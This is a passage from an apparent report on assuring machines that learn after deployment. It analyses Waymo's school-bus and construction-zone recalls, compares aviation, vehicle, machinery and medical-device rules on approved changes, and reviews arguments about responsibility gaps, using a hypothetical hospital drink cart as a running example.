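In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this change interacted with the existing feature so that the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road. The feature had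 not caused this before the August release.

The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it while its stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring recorded the event, which the company later identified as the first known case. In October its engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo validated the fix, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

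Meanwhile, the Austin school district was finding the violations separately. Its buses have cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that his department found the violations by reviewing the video and that bus drivers had not reported any.

Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one of them, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. Five occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, since the staged release took until 17 November. But Axios' *Waymo cars passed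 Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) reports at least three violations in Austin after Waymo had installed the fix.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept driving. The safety engineer Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, quotes the district's police chief, who said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

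Waymo answered its critics by citing its overall record, which it says includes one-twelfth as many pedestrian injury crashes as human drivers have. The comparison is relevant because many passengers would otherwise ride with human drivers, who also pass school buses. But the district was asking about school buses, and a good overall record can hide poor performance in one situation.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the defect, the last from 14 November.

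### What followed the recall

The violations became less frequent but did not stop. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. That is five more in about eight weeks, or 0.6 a week, although the schools were closed for part of that time.

One of the January violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

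This resembles the "resume" command that reaches the hospital cart while a nurse bends down in front of it. Changing the car's priorities could not have prevented the accident that might have followed, because the car did wait and a person gave it the wrong answer. An STPA that included remote assistants as controllers could have listed this command as unsafe.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether the remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the school bus incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the software fix, and it will also look for the causes of those later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March,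 according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Its statement that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because it compares almost a year after the fix with only the eight weeks between the first known event and the fix's completion. If there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 40 school weeks, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had dropped from 2.5 to 0.75. The later incidents show that the update did not remove every cause.

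### Would learning on the vehicle have helped?

Waymo updated the last car 56 days after the first known event. The committee decided on a fix after 38 days. The first cars received it 6 days later, and the rest of the fleet over the following 12. Most of the delay came from recognising a pattern, finding its cause and deciding to act, so on-board learning would have had to speed up those steps to shorten it much.

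It probably would not have done so, because the cars received no signal that passing the bus was a mistake. They hit nothing, and the citations went to the company. By the software's standard, driving on was a success because the car was no longer blocking the bus. A system that learned from such outcomes might even have strengthened the behaviour. Learning from other traffic would have been no better, since on 12 January four other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo car did.

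Each car also had too little experience to learn from. By December, Austin had documented about 20 violations and Atlanta six, so more than 99% of the 3,067 cars in the fleet had no documented violation. Only someone who compared many vehicles could see the increase.

A fixed rule in the safety filter would have been more useful. The car does not need to learn "Stay stopped while the red lights flash or the stop arm is out", because this was the law long before the software release. The car would still have to recognise the signals, and on 12 January it asked a human to confirm them. Regression tests could also have helped, if Waymo had replayed earlier school bus encounters with the August software to check whether the cars still waited. Waymo's filing does not describe the tests it ran before that release.

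The hospital cart's vinyl floor is a much better case for on-board learning, because the cart measures its own braking. On-board learning is most useful where the machine can detect its own errors without outside feedback.

### Comparing the two routes

The developer's engineers can repeat tests before a change takes effect and consult evidence that the machine does not have, such as the video from the buses. The quality of their review varies. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* cites earlier work that found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, expensive and prone to error. The same work found that engineers tend to overestimate how much evidence a change invalidates, which makes each update slower than necessary.

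Identical software makes it easier to pool evidence, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose an update to 1,000 carts contains an error that injures one person per 1,000 cart-days. The fleet then causes about one injury a day, or about 56 injuries if the developer takes 56 days to correct the error, as Waymo did.

Suppose instead that the carts learn individually and 50 of them acquire the same error. Together they injure someone about every 20 days, or only three people in the first 56 days. But each faulty cart causes an injury only once in almost three years, so the hospitals may never notice a pattern. If the errors go undetected, after about three years they will have injured as many people as the shared error. Carts that learn individually can still all make the same mistake if they learn from similar floors with the same update rule.

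Hazards that exist in only one place are hard for the developer to address. Engineers may never prioritize a slippery corridor in one of 200 hospitals, and retraining every cart on data from that corridor could make the others worse. The developer can often send local information without changing the model, for example by marking the corridor on the map as a 0.78 m/s zone. It can also investigate on site. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had worked with the school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions.

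### Restricting at once and relaxing later

The two routes can be combined so that the machine can restrict itself immediately, but only the developer can lift the restriction, after a review. The nuclear inspection robot described earlier follows a strict version of this rule. After a radiation halt, it stays where it is until people recover it.

Waymo uses a similar division for the whole fleet, although a committee rather than the car imposes the restriction. The company can change where and when its cars drive much faster than it can change how they drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places with a high risk of such floods. These are the delays in its filings:

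| Hazard | First event in the filing | Restriction on driving | Software fix on all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None reported | After 56 days |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development on 6 May |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After a review that began on 20 April, and again on 19 May | After 79 days |

Waymo's construction zone incidents show how difficult it is to decide when to lift a restriction. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and the company imposed new restrictions the next day. It updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways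 on 25 June. Among other changes, the new version made cars slow down whenever they detected a possible construction zone.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its November recall covered 4,488 vehicles and again provided only the restriction, not a final fix. Each time, Waymo could restrict driving quickly, but twice it lifted the restriction before it had solved the problem.

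The cart's designers could set stricter conditions for relaxing a speed limit than for tightening it. If the scale under the tray detected a spill, the cart would immediately limit itself to 0.83 m/s with hot drinks on board and report the event. The developer could send the same limit to every cart that day. Before lifting it, engineers would have to find the cause, test the correction on the affected floor and try it on a few carts for long enough to reveal a recurrence.

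This creates work for the developer. If each of 1,000 carts wrongly restricts itself once every 100 days, engineers receive ten cases a day. At two hours per case, that takes two or three people full-time. With fewer people, the backlog would grow and the fleet would gradually slow down. If restrictions expired automatically, the backlog would clear, but carts would also relax their limits without review. The restriction must also be safe, since a robotaxi that stops on a freeway or a cart that blocks a hospital bed creates a new hazard.

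A machine can restrict itself only if it detects a problem, and the cars in Austin did not. The district's proposal would have taken them off the road for just over eight hours a day, but left the decision to Waymo. California's freeway ban did not leave the company that choice.

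## What regulators allow to change after approval

California's freeway ban restricted where Waymo's cars could drive but not what software they could run. Regulators also have to decide how much software can change before it counts as a new product. If every correction needed a new approval, the hospital cart would keep overrunning its stopping limit on the new vinyl while regulators reviewed the application. But if corrections never needed approval, regulators would have assessed only the version first sold.

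Regulators of aircraft, road vehicles, machinery and medical devices differ on what they allow to change after approval. For a machine that learns, it matters most whether the manufacturer can have a range of future changes assessed in advance, and whether that range can cover hazards nobody has discovered yet.

### Aircraft: learning stops before approval

Aviation has the strictest rule. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on what it expects from machine learning. The guidance covers only offline learning, with a model that the developer has "frozen" by the time of approval. It excludes online learning, as well as reinforcement learning, in which software practises in an environment and receives rewards for good results.

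Freezing a neural network's weights suits the way EASA wants developers to build confidence in the network. Developers define the conditions in which it will operate, collect data that represent those conditions, train the network and test it on separate data. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse. All this evidence is about one set of weights, so it would no longer apply if the network kept learning in flight.

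Even a frozen network can lose its approval if the computer it runs on changes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that any such change requires an impact analysis, and that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

EASA also limits what frozen networks may do. Aviation standards give each piece of software a level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic down to E if it would not affect safety. For now, EASA will accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and networks trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Aviation standards otherwise let developers lower an item's level when an independent component guards against its failure, but EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning component. If EASA applies that restriction to learned controllers behind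 a safety filter, the filter would still prevent accidents, but it would lose part of its appeal because the developer would have to assure the controller to its full level anyway.

In November 2025 EASA followed the concept paper with its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning. But EASA states in its description of the proposal, which appears in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. Organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep records. The proposal would therefore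 allow fleet learning with a regulator overseeing the updates, in which an aircraft could collect evidence that its model is wrong but only people could change the model.

The rules are not yet law. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had yet to publish its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

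### Reinforcement learning is not the same as online learning

On 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the additions include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", which covers systems that operate with no human present. Its announcement does not list online learning.

Whether a system uses reinforcement learning is separate from whether it keeps learning in operation. The cart's driver could learn by trial and error in a million simulated corridors, after which engineers freeze it and test it like any other network. A cart that averages its logged stops keeps learning in operation without using reinforcement learning. Guidance on reinforcement learning therefore addresses how a model was developed and does not by itself settle whether the model may change after approval.

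Reinforcement learning creates its own difficulty because the driver's choices determine which situations it practises. If it learned early on to avoid narrow doorways, it may have practised them only a few times, however many corridors it drove through. A network trained on labelled images, by contrast, has a fixed data set that engineers can inspect for gaps.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect poor performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A model that is fixed at deployment needs this monitoring as much as one that keeps learning, because the floors, weather and traffic it encounters keep changing.

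The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications instead of general guidance, but it has reached nearly the same position. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Its first approvals will focus on fixed models. One early case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. It is level D software because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The FAA and the company have agreed on how to show compliance.

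Both agencies describe these limits as a starting point. EASA attributes its limits on criticality to the lack of operational experience and intends to revisit them.

### What freezing would cost the cart

If a regulator applied the aviation rule to the hospital cart, the deceleration would be frozen at 0.8 m/s², and the cart would overrun its stopping limit on any slipperier floor until an update arrived. The designers could avoid this by limiting the cart everywhere to 0.78 m/s, the speed for the slipperiest floor they expect, but a 50 m trip that takes 50 seconds at full speed would then take 64.

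Engineers could also replace learning with measurement. Aircraft software responds to airspeed without learning, because a fixed calculation turns each reading into a command. The cart's brief test braking at the start of each corridor could work the same way, with a fixed formula that turns the measured deceleration into a speed. Engineers could test that formula over the whole range of readings before release, and the cart would discard each reading at the end of the corridor.

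Even in a frozen program, the boundary between measuring and learning can be unclear. If the cart uses the average of its last 50 stops, the program is fixed but its behaviour depends on past stops. If a Gaussian process uses those stops to predict the grip in places where the cart has never braked, most engineers would call it learning. A reasonable test would be whether engineers can verify the calculation for every possible history. The average would probably pass if the cart also had a fixed outer limit, but a network that retrains itself would not.

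A regulator that looks only for the label "machine learning" might wrongly ban a carefully bounded average that someone described as learning, and accept an unbounded correction factor that someone described as calibration.

### Road vehicles: approving the manufacturer's processes as well

Many countries, including EU members, require approval before a type of car goes on sale and use technical rules that governments agree at the United Nations. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving that rely on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service.

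A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. An authority that assesses this system judges the company that will write the next update as well as the software already in the car. Monitoring in service then tests the claims in the safety case.

An earlier UN regulation, No. 156, deals with software updates in general. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects any function the approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval before sending the update to customers.

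This depends on the manufacturer recognising what an update will affect. Waymo's problem with school buses came from an interaction between its August 2025 release and an older feature. A company that had overlooked the interaction would also have omitted it from the assessment it showed to an authority. Monitoring therefore has to catch effects the assessment missed.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so NHTSA did not have to approve the August release. It acted only after the cars had started passing buses. Self-certification lets manufacturers make corrections faster, but it also lets them introduce mistakes just as quickly.

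### Machinery: changes that the manufacturer planned

If a manufacturer sold a cart that stays inside a hospital in Europe, the cart would come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, not the rules for aircraft or road vehicles. The regulation is due to replace the current machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It begins with recitals, numbered explanations that guide its interpretation, and one of them describes machinery that can learn new actions and become more autonomous.

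Under Recital 32, manufacturers should assess the software updates they foresee at the time of sale and the risks that might arise during the machine's life from "an intended evolution of its behaviour". If the manufacturer intends the cart to re-estimate its braking on every ward, the assessment would have to cover more than the version sold.

Annex III makes this binding for machinery with self-evolving behaviour. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

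The cart's defined task might be carrying drinks, and its movement space might be the corridors on its map. It could learn a quicker route between two wards, but it could not learn to cut through the isolation ward or relax its 1.0 m stopping limit. Learning the deceleration is a harder case, because a wrong value could itself lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer would have to show that the update rule prevents this, for example with a fixed outer limit of 0.78 m/s for the worst floor it expects.

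Some changes make a machine legally new. Under recital 26, a modification after sale is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires significant new protective measures.

Whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements. They need not repeat tests on parts of an assembly that the modification doesn't affect. Physical and digital changes count equally, so a hospital technician who rewrites the cart's speed rules could trigger the same duty as one who welds on a taller tray. The recital assumes that a person makes the change. If the cart makes it, who must act is part of the wider question of accountability.

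Under these conditions, tightening a limit is less likely to count as a substantial modification than loosening one. Suppose an unplanned update raises the cart's top speed on dry floors from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s. Its stopping distance grows from 1.0 to 1.32 m, which increases an existing risk. If the cart then needs a new sensor to detect people earlier, the modification is probably substantial. An update that lowers the speed to 0.83 m/s with hot drinks on board would normally reduce the risk, so it would not be substantial even if it was unplanned. EASA's ban on online learning makes no such distinction, so it would apply even to a learned estimate that only ever slowed an aircraft down on the runway.

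### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

Annex I lists products that need stricter assessment. These include safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and such systems when the manufacturer builds them into a machine. For both, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised for the task, rather than rely on its own assessment. Software sold separately can also be a safety component.

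People disagree about whether a network that the manufacturer trained and froze before sale counts as "self-evolving". The narrow reading covers only behaviour that can change after sale. This is the more natural meaning of the words, and it fits the recital about evolution during a machine's life. The broad reading includes frozen networks because their behaviour evolved during training and nobody programmed it line by line.

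There is a good safety argument for the broad reading. A frozen detector can miss people in fog just as a learning one can, and its designers may understand it no better. A notified body can also examine a frozen network more thoroughly, because the network does not change during the examination. But the broad reading makes the word "self-evolving" almost redundant, since the list already refers to machine learning.

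Under the narrow reading, a cart that improves its person detector on the ward would need the independent assessment, but a cart with a frozen detector could avoid it. Manufacturers would therefore have a reason to retrain detectors at their own site and send out updates, even where learning on the machine would be safer. Under the broad reading, both carts would need the assessment, so manufacturers could choose between them on technical grounds.

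### Medical devices: approving a plan for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers include a plan for future changes in their application to sell a device. This predetermined change control plan describes the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

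The hospital cart is not a medical device, but a plan for its braking estimate shows what each part has to do:

| Part of the plan | What it might contain for the cart |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | The cart may store a deceleration between 0.4 and 1.0 m/s² for each floor and drive at the matching speed, between 0.72 and 1.0 m/s. |
| Method | A lower value takes effect at once. A higher one needs 50 good stops spread over the floor and a separate measurement by a technician. After any overrun, the cart returns to the lower value. |
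| Impact | If the value is too high, the cart could need up to 1.75 m to stop. If it is too low, a 50 m trip could take 19 seconds longer and the cart would block beds more often. |

The guidance also allows changes that software makes automatically, without a person reviewing each one, and changes that differ between sites, provided that the plan describes them and the manufacturer shows how it will keep them safe. A device could therefore adapt to one hospital, which EASA's proposal would not allow. However, automatic local changes are harder to validate, because engineers have to test the update rule instead of a single version and then monitor the result at every site.

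The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), however, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

FDA staff review a change control plan before the device goes on sale, whereas under the AI Act some providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody outside the company has to judge whether the planned changes are sensible. The FDA's scheme is broader because it covers both retraining at the manufacturer's site and learning on the device.

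Article 43(4) of the AI Act provides for systems that keep learning. EASA intends to keep such systems out of certified environments for now, although it drafted its aviation proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator can be stricter where one failure can kill hundreds of people, but a developer cannot assume that a plan acceptable under one scheme would satisfy the other.

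### How precise a plan has to be

The machinery rules, the FDA's guidance and Article 43(4) all rely on the manufacturer to describe the permitted change in advance. In aviation, EASA's proposal would not let a certified model keep learning in flight even with a detailed advance description, and each new version would have to go through change control.

Where regulators accept advance descriptions of changes, the usefulness of a description depends on its precision. "The cart may adapt its speed to local conditions" would permit almost anything, including 2 m/s past a busy ward, while "The cart may use 0.8 m/s² on vinyl" permits only a single setting. A useful description falls between these and specifies the quantity that may change, its range, the evidence required and how to reverse the change if it turns out badly.

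A range can also be too wide to verify. A manufacturer that wants more freedom has to assess more possible versions before sale, which gives it a reason to keep the plan narrow, provided somebody checks the assessment. If nobody does, a vague plan takes no extra work and exempts more changes.

Small permitted changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows each update to raise the estimated collision rate by up to 2% in exchange for some other benefit. After ten such updates the rate could be 22% higher, and after 35 it could have doubled, even though each update complied. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the authority originally assessed, not with the version before it.

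The table below applies these approaches to four changes in the cart. Only the machinery rules would cover the cart, so the comparison is an analogy. Regulators might also judge individual cases differently.

| Change | EASA's proposal | Machinery rules | FDA-style plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart re-estimates its braking during operation | Excluded as online learning | Possible if the manufacturer assessed it and it cannot create a hazardous situation | Possible if the plan describes it |
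| The developer sends out a retrained person detector | Possible through controlled change | Not substantial if the manufacturer planned it | No new submission if it stays within the plan |
| The cart records spills as a hazard and slows to a speed already tested | Excluded if the cart learns the rule itself | Probably not substantial, because the risk falls | Possible only if the plan provides for such additions |
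| The developer fits a stronger brake and allows 1.2 m/s | Needs a new assessment of the change | Probably substantial if unplanned and new protection is necessary | Outside the braking plan above |

The third row is the difficult one, because it involves a hazard that the manufacturer did not know about when it wrote the description.

### Fitting an unknown hazard into a plan

When the cart's log shows that hard stops spill tea, the original risk assessment was incomplete, because the cart could have scalded someone on the day it was approved. Recital 26 does not cover this discovery, since it concerns modifications that create a hazard and the cart has not changed. A plan for future changes cannot correct that assessment because the plan is based on it.

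However, the cart's response to the discovery is a change, and a manufacturer can describe responses without knowing which hazards will require them. Suppose the designers offer the cart four responses to any new hazard: drive at no more than 0.83 m/s, brake at no more than 0.6 m/s², keep farther away from people, and avoid an area. Each can be on or off, which makes 16 combinations. Four of these limit braking but not speed, so the cart could need 1.33 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, and the update rule must exclude them. Testing the other 12 in each of the 72 situations listed earlier would take 864 tests. Engineers could finish these before release and do many of them in simulation.

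Recital 32 would require the manufacturer to assess the risks of the cart's planned evolution, which it can do for a short list of tested responses. Under a broader plan that let the cart add "any hazard that its software identifies", every addition would be planned, so none could be a substantial modification. But the manufacturer could not assess the risks of that plan, because nobody has written the rules that the cart would add.

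Even a tested response can be wrong for an unexpected hazard. For example, an automatic door might stay open for 4 seconds while the cart needs to travel 3.5 m to clear it. At 1.0 m/s the cart gets through in 3.5 seconds. At 0.83 m/s it needs 4.2 seconds, and the door closes on a tray of hot drinks. If the designers had not considered doors, their tests would not have revealed that slowing down for one hazard could cause another. The plan must therefore require the cart to use its fallback and wait for a person if spills or interventions increase after a new rule takes effect.

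In aviation, organisations are responsible for dealing with newly discovered hazards. In Halldale's article, regulatory staff at the training company CAE describe a continuing process in which people assess each new hazard, reduce the risk and check that the measure works. An aircraft's software can supply the data, but it does not add entries to the list that governs its own behaviour. This avoids having to describe unknown hazards in advance, but it delays sensible precautions even when they would have been obvious from the data.

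Some decisions about a new hazard cannot go into a plan. Before anyone has thought of scalds, nobody can state how severe they are, how many would be acceptable or what evidence would justify lifting the precaution. A new hazard needs a new safety goal, as Trapp expected, and people have to set it. The plan could let the cart slow to 0.83 m/s on the afternoon of the first recorded spill, but people would have to decide whether one scald in 10,000 trips is acceptable before the cart could speed up again.

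## Who is accountable when a system has changed its own hazard model

A plan for future changes can allow the hospital cart to revise its own braking estimate, but it does not settle who is accountable when a permitted revision leads to an injury. Suppose the cart raises its own speed limit and runs into a patient. The manufacturer can truthfully say that nobody at the company chose that speed, and the hospital can say that its staff followed the manual. Whether these facts excuse either of them depends on what "responsible" means.

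### Four meanings of responsibility

Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, draw on a classic list of the word's meanings by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Four of them matter here:

- *Role responsibility* is having a task or duty. The cart's braking software has the task of never storing a deceleration higher than the real one.
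- *Causal responsibility* is contributing to an outcome. People, software and floor polish can all have it.
- *Moral responsibility* is deserving blame or praise.
- *Legal liability* is owing compensation, or facing punishment or a court order.

Assigning a safety task to a machine determines what performs the task, but not who is to blame or liable if someone is hurt. If braking software does its task badly and contributes to an injury, nobody can sensibly blame the software and no court can make it pay damages. Ryan Conmy and colleagues follow the usual view that machines lack the mental capacity needed for blame and liability.

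People can also have one kind of responsibility without another. In an example from the same paper, a car misses a stop sign because its developers trained it on a public collection of more than 100,000 images, some mislabeled. The people who compiled the collection helped to cause the crash, but they never meant it for safety-critical use. The engineers who chose unsuitable data may be to blame.

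### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody can justly be blamed for some actions of learning machines. He holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

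One of his examples, which closely resembles the cart, is a Mars rover that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how easy each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented. The decision depended on experience that the rover gathered on Mars.

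Matthias concludes with five premises:

1. As programming moves from explicit instructions to neural networks and evolved programs, programmers lose the ability to check and correct what they have made.
2. The machine's behaviour depends less on its initial program and more on its surroundings, which nobody can fully predict.
3. Machines in changing surroundings have to learn during operation, and learning by trial and error involves mistakes.
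4. People often cannot supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has better information or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs that people can verify cannot do the same work.

If the first four claims are true, then for some of the machine's actions, nobody has enough control to deserve blame. The fifth means we cannot avoid the problem by not using the machines.

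Online learning strengthens the premises about surroundings and mistakes, because a cart that learns on the ward will behave differently on each floor and will sometimes store a wrong value. It also makes supervision harder, since a new speed can take effect before an engineer reviews it. Matthias later focused on this kind of learning in *From coder to creator* (2009), which describes machines that continuously change their original behaviour in ways the manufacturer cannot control.

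Online learning gives much less support to the other two premises. A frozen neural network is as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, and anyone can read a table of decelerations even if the cart updates it every hour. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct knowledge that a machine stores as explicit symbols. The claim that society cannot do without such machines is weakest for the cart, which could drive everywhere at 0.78 m/s and learn nothing, though its trips would take longer.

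### Replies to Matthias

Somebody decided to use a learning machine and set the limits on what it could learn. The cart's designers cannot predict which deceleration value it will store, but they can decide whether a false value may raise its speed to 1.0 m/s or only to 0.78 m/s. If they know that the stored value will sometimes be wrong and do nothing to limit the consequences, they can deserve blame for an injury that they could not have predicted in detail.

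Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote. He writes that the manufacturer of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it if the manual does not properly explain the dangers. He treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. The cart does have a safe alternative, so its designers have to justify choosing a learning system at all.

This reply is convincing when the limits were set carelessly. It gives no grounds for blaming anyone when an injury happens despite careful limits, but such injuries are not unique to learning machines. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through insurance.

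Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, takes the opposite view, that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible. By responsibility he means having to answer for a harm, whether or not one deserves blame. He argues that people are answerable if they caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything right. He gives the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an explanation and cannot dismiss the death as nothing to do with him.

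On this view, the cart's programmers, its testers and the hospital staff who used it may all owe the patient an answer, which is a good reason to reject the excuse "the cart learned it by itself". But Kiener does not show that anybody deserves blame, and when a dozen people are answerable, each may leave the explaining to the others.

People might also take responsibility in advance. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* discusses Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a military commander should accept liability before using an autonomous machine. It rejects their version but considers whether people can take on responsibility by declaring it, much as they give permission by consenting. The cart's manufacturer could declare that it will answer for anything the cart learns. The patient would then know whom to approach, and the company would have a reason to set careful limits. However,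 the declaration would not make the company blameworthy if it had done everything right.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm beforehand. Matthias's argument concerns culpability, so it can succeed even if the designers still have a duty to prevent harm and to explain what happened.

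### From an incomplete specification to an uncompensated patient

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, connect the problem of blame to engineering and law. They describe three gaps:

- The *semantic gap* lies between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The cart's designers wanted it to deliver drinks without hurting anyone, but they specified that it must stop within 1.0 m.
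- The *responsibility gap* arises when people contribute to harm without the control or knowledge that would make them deserve blame.
- The *liability gap* arises when nobody has to compensate the injured person, who then bears the loss.

Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to the same causes: unpredictable surroundings, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A cart that edits its own hazard model is less predictable and takes over more decisions from people.

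To narrow the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues suggest that engineers, users and lawyers judge borderline cases during design, then adjust their judgements and principles until the two agree. Such a group might have decided in advance whether the cart should spill tea rather than bump into someone. But they acknowledge that this does not cover harm that originates after the design phase, which is when online learning takes place.

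Burton and colleagues explain the liability gap through English law. If a porter carelessly pushes a trolley into a patient, the hospital is vicariously liable and must pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. Vicarious liability requires an employee to have committed a legal wrong, which an autonomous cart cannot do because it is not a legal person. A patient hit by a cart would therefore have to prove that the hospital itself was negligent. The hospital could reduce its liability by replacing porters with carts, even if the carts were more dangerous. Burton and colleagues propose a law that would make the user of an autonomous system liable as if the system were an employee.

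A claim against the manufacturer did not close this accountability gap under the older European product liability rules, which the United Kingdom adopted in its Consumer Protection Act 1987. Software supplied over the internet was unlikely to count as a product. A manufacturer could also escape liability if the defect arose after it supplied the product, as defects in learned behaviour often do.

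### Can anyone tell a learning error from a design error?

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, ask how confidently engineers can distinguish a learned error from a design error. Responsibility for a design error points to the developer, but for a learned error it may point to whoever supplied the data, or to nobody. Porter and colleagues expect the distinction to be difficult because engineers approve a type of system, and each copy then learns from different data.

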